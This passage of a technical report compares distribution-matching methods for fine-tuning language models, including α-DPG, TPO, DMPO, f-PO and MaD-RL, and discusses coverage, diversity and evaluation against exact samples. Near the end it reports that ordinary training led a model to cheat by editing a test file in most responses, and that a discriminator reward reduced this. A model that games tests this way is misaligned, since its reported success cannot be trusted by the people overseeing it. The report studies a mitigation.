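| Rank-biased GRPO | 67.7 | 86.0 | 7 | 6 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 10 | 6 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 5 | 4 |
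| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | – | – |
| α-DPG, α = 0.97 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 14 | 4 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 15 | 5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 16 | 6 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 14 | 3 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.997 | 72.2 | 83.5 | 12 | 6 |

GRPO is well ahead of the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at about 16 attempts and solves 11 more problems at 256. The same reversal appeared in earlier work by He, Fried and Welleck.

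Raising α moves α-DPG from coverage towards precision. With α = 0.25, the model solved more problems in 256 attempts than any other model, and its pass@1 was almost 7 points above the base model's. It beat rank-biased GRPO with four or more attempts, despite a lower pass@1. With α of 0.995 or more, α-DPG performed about as well as the methods that maximize reward, as the theory predicts.

ReMax was the exception among the reward-maximizing methods. It solved six more problems than α-DPG with α = 0.999, though its pass@1 was about 2 points lower. With α = 0.96, α-DPG matched ReMax's pass@1 and solved three more problems.

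For every baseline, at least one α-DPG run did as well or better on both measures. However, the comparison included 13 α-DPG runs with different values of α and only one run of each baseline. More runs give a method more chances to do well, especially when the test problems are also used to compare settings.

The results for neighbouring values of α give an idea of the noise. Coverage dropped by nine problems between α = 0.96 and α = 0.97, then rose by four at α = 0.98. Most of the drop is probably chance, because such a small change in α hardly affects the pseudo-rewards. For a proof with u = 4, u^(1−α) changes from 1.06 to 1.04.

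The model trained with α = 0.25 solves only four more problems than the base model, gaining seven and losing three. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. In another version of the paper, where Kruszewski and colleagues estimated each problem's normalizing constant in advance, α = 0.5 came first with 88.5%, followed by α = 0.25 with 87.0% and the base model with 86.0%. In both versions, low α preserves coverage while improving precision, but the best α and the size of the gain over the base model remain uncertain.

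### Which problems became unsolvable

Kruszewski and colleagues call a problem easy for a model if at least 80% of the model's attempts succeed, medium if 20% to 80% do, and hard if fewer than 20% do but at least one succeeds. For the base model, 64 test problems were easy, 64 medium, 45 hard and 27 unsolved.

Training with α = 0.999 made 53 medium problems easy and 24 hard ones medium or easy, but 14 hard ones became unsolved. With α = 0.25, only 26 medium problems became easy and 14 hard ones became medium, but just three hard ones became unsolved. A model can therefore be better on average and still solve fewer problems, because the gain comes from problems that the base model could already solve within a few attempts.

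The published diagram for GRPO shows 24 problems lost and three gained. That would leave 49 unsolved and give a pass@256 of 75.5%, but the results table reports 81.0%. The diagrams for both versions of GRPO also start from a base model with 28 unsolved problems instead of 27. These diagrams probably come from an earlier evaluation, so the table above leaves out their counts.

A problem counts as "unsolved" here if all 256 attempts failed, but the model may still be able to solve it. A model that proves a theorem in 0.5% of attempts still has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the gained and lost problems must be cases like this.

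### Variety of tactics and premises

Coverage depends on variety only indirectly, so Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the variety of the proofs. A tactic is a Lean command that turns a goal into simpler ones. A premise is a previously proved result that the proof uses, such as the fact that the order of multiplication doesn't matter. For each problem, they counted how often each tactic and premise appeared in the 256 generated proofs and computed two indices from the proportions qᵢ:

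Shannon index = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

Simpson index = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

The Shannon index is the entropy of the choices. The Simpson index is the chance that two random choices differ. Both are zero if every proof uses the same tactic or premise.

| Model | Premises, Shannon | Premises, Simpson | Tactics, Shannon | Tactics, Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.14 | 0.88 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Pass@k training | 4.27 | 0.89 | 2.84 | 0.79 |
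| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 3.94 | 0.87 | 2.67 | 0.78 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 3.87 | 0.86 | 2.65 | 0.78 |
| Rank-biased GRPO | 3.23 | 0.79 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| ReMax | 2.92 | 0.71 | 1.86 | 0.61 |
| GRPO | 2.60 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 2.54 | 0.66 | 1.57 | 0.55 |

A Shannon index of 4.14 corresponds to an even choice among about 63 premises, 3.87 to about 48, and 2.60 to about 13. Models that used a wider variety of premises generally had higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

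Among the models that solved the most problems, premise variety is only loosely related to the number solved. The model with α = 0.25 solved the most, but three others in the table used more varied premises. The diversity indices apparently cover all generated proofs, including wrong ones, and dropping wrong proofs can reduce variety without losing any solution. An index computed from correct proofs alone would better test how well the policy matches the target.

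Kruszewski and colleagues also examined 16 proofs from each model for one test problem. The GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof all 16 times. The base model gave high probability to the proofs from every trained model. This fits the view that training mostly reweights what the base model can already do, though one problem is little evidence for such a general claim.

### What the experiment says about the cause

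Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL. But GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and GPG had no KL penalty in this experiment, so they maximized only the pass rate and weren't minimizing reverse KL to any tilted target. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the pass-rate objective rather than the KL term, because the pass rate doesn't depend on how probability is divided among correct answers.

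The run with β = 0.1 is a more direct test of reverse KL. For a problem that the base model solves half the time, 99.995% of samples from the tilted target at this β pass, so this target is almost the same as the filtered one. Yet the model from this run solved one more problem than the base model. It may have kept its coverage because it was still far from the target after 200 steps, with a pass@1 of 60.7%. GRPO programs also often compute the penalty in a way that gives a different gradient, as explained earlier. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reverse KL caused the other models' loss of coverage.

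Testing a single penalty strength also gives little evidence of what KL penalties can do. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of the penalty strength β on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and compared the results with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 gave more varied solutions than replay and a slightly higher pass@8, 0.83 against 0.80. On the MathIR task, the same β also gave more varied solutions, but pass@8 was only 0.21, compared with 0.82 for replay.

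Low α may also give good coverage because it puts more weight on problems with fewer correct proofs, which has nothing to do with variety within a problem. At the first training step, as noted earlier, changing the divergence only rescales the update for each problem, so α only affects how much each problem counts. With the normalizing constant estimated from four proofs, u is 4 if one proof is correct and 4/3 if three are. At α = 0.25, the gap in pseudo-reward between a correct and an incorrect proof is 2.83 with one correct proof and 1.24 with three. At α = 0.999, both gaps are about 1.

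Low α therefore focuses training more on hard problems from the start, and solving more of them raises pass@256 directly. A run that maximized reward with the same extra weight on hard problems could show how much of the benefit comes from this weighting.

### Other models and tasks

In the conference paper, Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge the instability at low α described earlier, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. Their proposal to raise α during training remains untested.

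The other version of the paper has results for two more models. Kruszewski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 1,000 steps on the 2,304 hardest problems from the MATH dataset. These problems have ordinary written solutions instead of Lean proofs. They tested the model on the 272 problems in Minerva, a different dataset.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.4 | 61.8 |
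| Pass@k training | 13.3 | 61.4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 16.0 | 64.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 15.5 | 61.8 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 16.1 | 63.2 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 17.8 | 64.4 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 21.5 | 64.7 |
| Rank-biased GRPO | 29.2 | 63.3 |
| ReMax | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 30.1 | 62.5 |
| RLOO | 30.4 | 63.3 |
| GRPO | 30.9 | 61.0 |

The precision results follow the same pattern as in Lean, but the loss of coverage almost disappears. GRPO solved only two fewer problems than the base model, and RLOO solved four more while nearly tripling pass@1. α = 0.9 had the highest coverage, but it solved only four more problems than RLOO and its pass@1 was 9 points lower, which is a poor trade for most uses.

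Kruszewski and colleagues suspect that estimating each normalizing constant from only four answers kept lower values of α from doing better. Errors in this estimate hardly matter near α = 1, where u^(1−α) is close to 1 for every correct answer. But their explanation is doubtful, because the Lean comparison mentioned earlier found no clear advantage in using 128 samples.

The second model was Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B, another Lean prover, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. The preliminary results cover only GRPO and α-DPG with α = 0.5. On 200 held-out problems, GRPO improved little beyond 8 attempts. α-DPG did better than GRPO beyond 16 attempts and better than the base model at every number of attempts. This supports the main result in a setting with much longer responses, where large errors in the probability ratios are more likely.

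As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of α-DPG.

Errors also do unusually little harm when Lean checks the proofs. The model with α = 0.25 still gets 38% of its attempts at the test problems wrong, but Lean rejects those before anyone relies on them. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that weaker adherence to the filter would be more worrying if the filter enforced rules about a model's behaviour. A developer could run the check on every response before releasing it, as some methods related to distribution matching do, but the checker must then be available when the model is in use.

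## Simpler targets: a group of sampled responses or a set of categories

f-DPG needs a normalizing constant for a target over all possible text, and its weights depend on ratios of whole-response probabilities, which can be extreme. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 match a smaller distribution instead. Some define the target only over a few responses to the same prompt, so the constant is a sum of a few known terms. Others fix only the share of responses that should fall into each of several categories.

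### Target Policy Optimization

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, introduced a method of the first kind, called TPO. For each prompt, it samples K candidates from the current policy, scores them, and rescales the policy's probabilities so that they add up to one within the group:

p_i = π(x_i) / ( π(x₁) + … + π(x_K) )

It then standardizes the scores within the group, as GRPO does. With u_i for the standardized score, the target is

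q_i = p_i exp(u_i) / ( p₁ exp(u₁) + … + p_K exp(u_K) )

This is a tilted target whose base model is the current policy and whose set of possible responses is the group. The p_i in the formula for q are fixed at their values when the group was sampled. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy −Σ q_i log p_i, which equals the forward KL from q to the policy's group distribution plus a constant.

Since log p_i = log π(x_i) − log Σπ(x_j), and the q_i sum to one, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to log π(x_i) is p_i − q_i. Each update therefore pushes log π(x_i) up or down in proportion to q_i − p_i, and the updates stop when the two distributions match. These weights always lie between −1 and 1, whereas forward KL over all text can give a rare response a weight in the thousands.

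Suppose a group contains responses 1, 2 and 3 from the four-response example, and the policy is still the base model.

| Response | Reward | Standardized score u | Policy p | Target q | Update q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.526 | 0.118 | −0.409 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.316 | 0.588 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.158 | 0.294 | 0.136 |

Response 4 has the highest reward, but it is not in the group, so the target does not cover it. If each response has its own parameter, response 4's parameter does not change, and an exact fit to the other three lowers its probability from 5% to about 4.6%. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so its probability could rise or fall. Kaddour names this as a limitation, since the method only redistributes probability among the candidates in the group.

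If all the candidates fail, their standardized scores are zero and the target equals the current policy, so the first update on that group is zero. If one of 16 candidates succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the target multiplies the odds of the successful candidate by e^4.13 ≈ 62. If half of them succeed, the factor is only e² ≈ 7.4. Standardizing also removes the scale of the rewards, so a group in which one candidate scores 0.001 and the rest score 0 gets the same sharp target as a group with one real success.

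Kaddour tested TPO on small transformers that had to output ten binary tokens and were rewarded only if the whole sequence was right. TPO's final error was 7.4%, compared with 50.4% for GRPO. The error was above 99% when an ordinary policy gradient replaced the fit to a target, with the same candidates and scores.

The language-model tests used models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters and 16 candidates per prompt. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, TPO learned faster than GRPO, but both ended at about 85–87%. On a graph-colouring task with Qwen3-1.7B, TPO reached a score of about 0.96, while GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps. The graph-colouring scores come from the training problems, so they show that TPO learned faster, but not that it performs better on new problems.

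### The target moves with the policy

The methods in earlier sections fit one fixed target built from the base model. TPO instead builds a new target from the current policy in every round, so the tilts accumulate. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an idealized version that covers all responses and fits each target exactly. After n rounds at temperature τ, the policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(n r(x)/τ). In the four-response example with τ = 1, ten rounds give the tilted target for β = 0.1, which almost always produces response 4. Without a separate penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model, repeated matching becomes reward maximization.

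The definition of p_i also matters for long responses. Kaddour computes it from the sum of the token log-probabilities. If the log-probabilities of two 400-token candidates differ by 0.05 per token on average, one candidate is e²⁰ ≈ 500 million times as probable as the other. A factor of 62 can't offset that, so a correct but less probable candidate would get almost no update. Qu and colleagues avoid this by dividing each candidate's probability by the probability it had when it was sampled, so every group starts out uniform. This also makes sense statistically, because likely responses already appear in groups more often.

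Qu and colleagues also show that the first GRPO-style update on a new group is a reverse-KL step towards a target of this kind, which suggests trying other divergences. They compared forward and reverse KL in 15 combinations of task, model and temperature. Forward KL had higher pass@k than reverse KL in 13 of them, and than the matching policy-gradient method in all 15.

This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of forward KL, and it comes from a setting where the weights can't explode. But with yes-or-no rewards, as noted earlier, the choice of divergence only rescales the first update for each prompt. So the advantage must come from how much each prompt counts or from later updates on the same responses, not simply from forward KL covering more of the target. *EMA Policy Gradient* extends the idea to any f-divergence by using a ratio normalized within the group in the general gradient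 formula, and some of the resulting weightings led to faster learning than the standard one.

### DMPO: matching as an addition to GRPO

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposed Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). Its target depends only on the rewards:

q_i = exp(r_i/α) / ( exp(r₁/α) + … + exp(r_K/α) )

This target doesn't depend on the base model or the current policy, so two candidates with equal rewards get equal probability. Here α is a temperature, unrelated to the α of the α-divergences. DMPO adds the mean squared difference between q and the policy's group distribution to the usual GRPO loss.

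Li, Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation of forward KL that they chose because its gradient stays bounded. The approximation is loose because, close to the target, forward KL is about half the sum of (p_i − q_i)²/q_i, which puts more weight on errors in rare responses, while the squared error weights all candidates equally.

A larger difference is that they compute the policy's group distribution from each response's average log-probability per token, to avoid favouring short responses. Suppose two 400-token responses have rewards that differ by 0.1, and α = 1. The target makes the better one e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as probable as the other. To match this ratio, their average log-probabilities per token must differ by 0.1, so their total log-probabilities must differ by 40. The policy would then produce the better response about 2 × 10¹⁷ times as often as the other. A perfect fit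 therefore wouldn't give the proportional sampling that the paper claims, except between responses with equal rewards and equal lengths.

The main test uses NP-Bench, a set of ten hard optimization problems such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a standard heuristic algorithm and counts invalid solutions as zero. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 43.9% with DMPO and 40.1% with GRPO, and the best other baseline scored 41.3%. On a version of the benchmark with images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO averaged 44.5% and GRPO 42.5%.

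These results show better solutions but don't directly show more varied ones. The DMPO policy had lower entropy during training than the GRPO policy, which Li, Li and colleagues interpret as "structured diversity". The paper's comparison of divergences is also hard to use because its GRPO scores match those for the image benchmark, while its squared-error scores match those for the text benchmark. The apparent advantage of squared error over Jensen–Shannon could therefore come from the change of benchmark. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also relies on exact reward checks, and its method can't find a valid solution that no candidate contains.

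### f-PO: groups of two from preference data

Preference data usually consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, treat each pair as a group of two. Let s be the policy's share for the preferred response x_w over the rejected response x_l:

s = σ( β [ log(π(x_w)/a(x_w)) − log(π(x_l)/a(x_l)) ] )

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The target gives the preferred response a share of 1 − ε and the rejected one ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The loss is the f-divergence between these two-way distributions:

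(1 − ε) f( s/(1 − ε) ) + ε f( (1 − s)/ε )

With f(t) = −log t and ε close to zero, the loss becomes −log s, the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With f(t) = t log t, it becomes the loss of an earlier method, EXO. In this report's terms, DPO uses forward KL and EXO uses reverse KL. Han and colleagues swap the two names, and their α is 1 minus the α used here.

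For a single pair, every divergence has the same optimum, s = 1 − ε. The choice of divergence matters because one policy has to fit many pairs, some of them mislabelled. Suppose ε = 0.01 and the policy strongly favours the rejected response, with s = 0.01. The gradient of the loss with respect to the expression inside σ then has magnitude 0.98 for forward KL but only 0.09 for reverse KL. At s = 0.5, where the policy favours neither response, the magnitudes are 0.49 and 1.15. Forward KL therefore gives the largest corrections on pairs where the policy most strongly favours the rejected response, while reverse KL gives very small ones there, which may help if those pairs are mislabelled.

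Han and colleagues compared six divergences on Pythia-2.8B with conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, using GPT-4 as the judge. The best was an α-divergence with α = 0.9 on the scale used here, which is close to reverse KL. In the overall comparison, f-PO's responses beat those of the model before preference training 80.5% of the time, against 73.0% for EXO and 58.0% for DPO. A win rate measures the quality of single responses, so a policy can lose variety without lowering its win rate.

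The gains were smaller on newer models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, f-PO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 45.3%, against 44.7% for SimPO, the strongest baseline. That version of f-PO uses SimPO's scoring, which leaves out the base model, and Han and colleagues report the best result from a range of α values.

A pair constrains the model even less than a larger group does. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response drops from 1% to 0.5% and the rejected one from 1% to 0.01%, the ratio rises from 1 to 50. The probability they lose goes to responses outside the pair, whose quality nobody has judged.

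### Setting the shares of categories

The second simplification replaces individual responses with categories. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, lets the developer set the share of each category, such as the language of a solution. A fixed rule assigns each response x to a category z(x). The policy gives category z a total probability π(z), and the target share is p(z). With five categories, the target is just five numbers that add up to one.

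To derive the reward, we first need the gradient of a category's share. It is the sum of ∇π(x) over the responses in the category, which we can write as an average over the policy's samples:

∇π(z) = E_π[ 1{z(x) = z} ∇log π(x) ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for responses in the category and 0 for the rest. By the chain rule, the gradient of a divergence D is the sum of ∂D/∂π(z) × ∇π(z) over the categories. Each sampled response contributes only through its own category, so

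∇D = E_π[ ∂D/∂π(z(x)) × ∇log π(x) ]

To reduce D, a response should therefore get the reward −∂D/∂π(z), plus any constant. For the two KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon, this reward is the pseudo-reward from the general gradient formula, with category shares replacing response probabilities. Squared error, half the sum of (π(z) − p(z))², is not an f-divergence because it depends on the difference between the shares rather than their ratio.

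In training, Kulkarni and colleagues replace π(z) with the category's frequency in the group of responses to the same prompt. Suppose the target gives five categories 20% each, and the categories appear 8, 4, 3, 1 and 0 times in a group of 16 responses.

| Divergence | Reward | A: 8 of 16 | B: 4 | C: 3 | D: 1 | E: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | p − π | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.14 | none |
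| Forward KL | p/π − 1 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 2.20 | none |
| Reverse KL | log(p/π) | −0.92 | −0.22 | 0.06 | 1.16 | none |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((p + π)/(2π)) | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 | none |

All four rewards favour the same categories, but forward KL favours the single response in category D most strongly. Category E needs the largest correction but gets none because no sampled response falls in it.

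A target that sets only category shares specifies less than a moment-constrained target, which also keeps the base model's proportions within each category. The category rewards would be the same even if all the Hindi solutions to a problem were identical. Only the separate KL penalty to the starting model discourages this.

### Missing categories and biased counts

If a category makes up 2% of the policy's responses, 72% of groups of 16 responses contain none of it. At 0.1%, 98% of groups contain none. The update uses only the gradients of sampled responses, so a group without the category has no term that specifically raises the category's probability, and training can correct a category less often as it becomes rarer.

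In the extreme case, all 16 responses in a group belong to category A. Each gets the same negative reward from the distribution term, and GRPO subtracts the group average, which leaves zero. Even without this subtraction, the update would only shift probability from A to everything else, including unwanted categories. Kulkarni and colleagues report that some runs reduced a wanted category to below 2% of responses.

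Forward KL gives more weight to categories as they become rarer, which is supposed to offset their rarity, but estimating π from counts in a group of 16 caps the ratio p/π. Take a category with a target share of 20% and a current share of 1%. With exact shares, its average contribution to the update, π(z) × (p(z)/π(z) − 1), is 0.19. With counts from groups of 16, the average is only 0.2 × 0.149 − 0.01 ≈ 0.02, because the category appears in just 14.9% of groups.

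Each response also counts towards the frequency used to judge it. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) show in *Sample What You Say* that, for squared error, the resulting bias pushes the policy towards fewer outcomes. They instead compare each response with the frequency among the other responses in the group. This removes the bias from the reward, but subtracting the group average reintroduces a small bias that shrinks as the group grows.

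Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave heads a probability of 67.8% when asked to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 4.1%. They also tried the reward for total variation, which keeps only the sign of the error. It worked about as well on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes. In a group of 64 responses, the sign for a rare outcome depends only on whether another response has the same outcome. The average reward therefore stays positive until the outcome's probability reaches about 1.1%, even if its target is 0.1%.

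### The MaD-RL experiments

Kulkarni and colleagues ran all their experiments on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with five categories and three random seeds for each setting. They used a uniform target, which gives every category 20%, and a peaked target, which gives three categories a third each and the other two nothing. Reverse KL is infinite for the peaked target, so they gave the two excluded categories a small positive share when training with that divergence.

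In the synthetic task, the model must name one item from a set of five, such as the oceans, and every valid answer is equally correct. The next table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target on new topics when the prompt lists the five options. The share of invalid answers is in brackets.

| Training reward | Uniform target | Peaked target |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.090 (0.7%) | 0.200 (0.8%) |
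| Forward KL | 0.047 (1.9%) | 0.147 (3.1%) |
| Reverse KL | 0.050 (1.4%) | 0.185 (4.0%) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.072 (0.6%) | 0.191 (1.0%) |

Training with forward KL gave the best fit on both targets, with or without the list of options, as measured by all four divergences. But these measurements include only valid answers. Without the list, 24% of the forward-KL model's answers on the peaked target were invalid, compared with 10% for Jensen–Shannon.

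The peaked version excludes the first two options in alphabetical order, so besides matching, it tests whether a model can apply that rule to topics it has not seen. With forward KL and the list, the divergence was only 0.020 on the training topics.

The other experiments reward correct answers as well. On two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder MATH, the categories are English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi and French. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, they are Python, C++, Java, Go and JavaScript. Left alone, the model writes almost everything in English or Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first fine-tuned it to use all five. They then combined the rewards as

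α × correctness + (1 − α) × distribution reward

where α, the weight on correctness, was 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 or 0.55. Their headline figures are medians over these four weights and three seeds.

Reverse KL had the lowest median divergence in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. Forward KL was best in the sixth, CodeContests with the uniform target. The evidence for reverse KL comes mostly from the three peaked targets, where its medians were about 0.006 and those of squared error ranged from 0.022 to 0.095. On MATH with the uniform target, all four medians were within 0.002 of each other, too close to rank.

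Controlling the shares reduced median accuracy on a single attempt by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. On CodeContests, for example, median accuracy was between 31.7% and 35.2% with controlled shares and 37.9% without. Some loss is expected when the target moves solutions away from the model's strongest languages. The experiment can't separate this effect from a change in skill within each language, because the model's outputs determine which problems are solved in which language. Training on correctness alone also had a drawback, since the model drifted towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests.

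### Why did the ranking reverse?

Kulkarni and colleagues leave open why forward KL did best on the synthetic task and reverse KL did best on the others. Too many things differed between the tasks to isolate the cause. The later tasks added a correctness reward and initial fine-tuning, used a group size of 16 instead of 32 and 1,200 training steps instead of 6,000, and required full solutions instead of short answers.

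One possible cause is the scale of the rewards. On the synthetic task, GRPO divides the distribution reward by its standard deviation, so its size hardly matters. When a correctness reward is added, the size of the distribution reward determines how much influence it has. In the example with 16 responses, the gap between the highest and lowest reward is 0.44 for squared error, 0.55 for Jensen–Shannon, 2.08 for reverse KL and 2.80 for forward KL. The same α therefore gives squared error and Jensen–Shannon much less influence than the two KL divergences.

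Scale also depends on the target. For an excluded category that makes up 10% of the group, forward KL gives −1, Jensen–Shannon −0.35 and squared error −0.1. Reverse KL gives −4.6 if the category's small substitute share is 0.1%. Reverse KL thus has an advantage on peaked targets when correctness competes for influence. The results for different weights are partly consistent with this:

| Training reward | MATH, 10% weight | MATH, 45% weight | CodeContests, 10% weight | CodeContests, 45% weight |
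|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.218 | 0.055 |
| Forward KL | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Reverse KL | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.012 |

These are average divergences from the peaked target, and the percentages are the weight on the distribution reward. As that weight rises, the gap narrows until forward KL does almost as well as reverse KL. But each number is an average of only three runs, and the results on GSM8K are too erratic to show a trend. A proper test would rescale the four rewards to have equal influence and add the correctness reward to the synthetic task, changing nothing else.

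### When the target is known only from examples

All these methods need a formula for the target. For qualities such as a natural writing style, a developer may have only examples written by people. The developer then has samples from the target but can't score a response under it, which is the opposite of the usual situation in f-DPG.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, published in July, train a second model, called a discriminator, to tell human responses from the policy's. If p is the human distribution, the best possible discriminator gives a response the probability

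D(x) = p(x) / ( p(x) + π(x) )

of being human. The ratio p(x)/π(x) is then D/(1 − D), so the discriminator supplies the quantity that f-DPG would otherwise compute from the two scores. The policy's reward is D(x) if the response passes a correctness check and zero if it fails. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, since the ratio changes as the policy does.

Damani and colleagues link this reward to an f-divergence called Vincze–Le Cam. Leaving the correctness check aside, the gradient of that divergence would use D² as the weight. A policy gradient that treats D as a fixed reward instead reduces KL(p||m), one of the two terms in Jensen–Shannon, where m is the even mixture of p and π. Vincze–Le Cam and KL(p||m) are each zero only when the policy matches the human distribution.

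In a bug-fixing task, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on correctness alone led the model to rewrite whole programs. In another task, the model could cheat by editing the test file. Ordinary training produced cheating in over 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty. The discriminator reduced this to about 1%, although 10% of the example solutions also contained cheating.

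The discriminator can also learn the wrong differences. When given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's story lengths swung widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier, but the policy then matches only the features in those descriptions.

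## Checking the fit against exact samples

Go and colleagues estimated their divergences from the policy's own samples, which can miss responses that the policy rarely produces. Exact samples from the target include those responses, so they can reveal when the policy produces them less often than it should.

### A policy that looks well fitted

Suppose a filter accepts two kinds of response, A and B, and each kind makes up half of the target. A policy always passes the filter and has the right proportions within each kind, but it produces kind B only once in 10,000 responses. About 90% of batches of 1,000 samples from this policy will contain only kind A.

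In such a batch, P(x)/π(x) is about Z/2 for every response, so the estimate of Z is about half its true value. The estimated ratio u is then about 1 for every response, as it would be if the policy matched the target perfectly.

| Measure | Estimate from the batch | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 100% | 100% |
| Forward KL | 0 | 3.91 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.69 |
| Effective sample size | 100% | 0.04% |

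The effective sample size estimates how many exact samples would be as informative as a weighted batch, expressed as a fraction of the batch size. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) warns that when the samples come from the model, this measure does not detect modes of the target that the model has missed. It adds that samples from the target reveal these modes but can be hard to obtain.

Ten exact samples would almost certainly reveal this policy's poor fit, because the chance that all ten are of kind A is about 1 in 1,000. Each response of kind B is 5,000 times as probable under the target as under the policy, so it contributes log 5,000 ≈ 8.5 to the average that defines forward KL.

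Even the true reverse KL is small when a policy drops much of the target. A policy that reproduces a share s of the target perfectly and drops the rest has a reverse KL of log(1/s), which is 0.69 for half the target and only 2.3 for a tenth of it. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which compares sampling methods for continuous distributions, recommends forward measures for this reason.

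Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples from a filtered target. The forward KL is then the average of log P(x) − log π(x) over these samples, minus log Z. Z cancels when we compare two policies, so the policy that gives the samples the higher average log-probability has the lower forward KL. The samples must not have been used in training, and there must be enough of them. Even 250 samples have an 8% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the target.

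Exact samples can change which method looks better. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small story-writing model towards a target that weights each story by a classifier's probability that it is toxic. The paper compares KL-DPG with PPO, a common algorithm for maximizing reward with a KL penalty, using 2,000 exact samples that took several hours to collect. PPO had the lower reverse KL (0.98 against 1.09), so it would have looked better on that measure alone, but its forward KL was higher (1.32 against 1.12) because it covered less of the target.

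### How PosteriorBench works

In November 2026, Xun and colleagues released PosteriorBench, which scores methods against exact samples from 21 filtered targets. They aim to study rare misbehaviour. A developer may want typical examples of something a model does once in 100,000 responses, without generating millions to find them.

Xun and colleagues used the base model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million responses to each of 20 short prompts from real conversations, with at most 50 tokens per response. They then searched these billion responses for seven simple features, such as an em dash, a Chinese character, a swear word or a mention of goblins. For each feature, they considered only prompts with at least 500 responses containing it, and chose the prompt where it was rarest, the one where it was most common and one in the middle. This gave 21 tasks, on which the base model's pass rate,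 the share of its responses containing the feature, runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Each task has 250 exact samples that none of the methods use. A trained policy generates 1,024 responses, and at least 10% must pass the filter. Xun and colleagues then measure forward and reverse KL between the target and π_V, the policy's distribution over its passing responses. They cap each exact sample's contribution to the forward KL at 50. A policy that misses the 10% threshold gets the scores of a policy that always repeats one fixed passing response, including a forward KL of 50.

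Computation is estimated by counting model inferences. Generating a response, scoring one and computing a gradient on one each count as one inference. This simplification favours f-DPG, which used up to 1.9 times as much computation per counted inference as plain generation, compared with 1.08 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

The baseline is rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the base model's passing responses. Xun and colleagues spend three quarters of its budget on finding these responses and the rest on training. They compare it with these methods:

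- KL-DPG and JS-DPG, which sample from the current policy.
- Generation with distributional control (GDC), the method of Khalifa and colleagues, which also minimizes forward KL but samples from an older copy of the policy.
- GFlowNet fine-tuning, which uses a squared-error loss to make the policy's probability for each response proportional to P(x). It stores good responses and trains on them repeatedly.
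- Contrastive twist learning (CTL), from Zhao and colleagues. It freezes the base model and trains a small network to estimate the chance that a partial response will end up passing, then uses these estimates to adjust the next-token probabilities.

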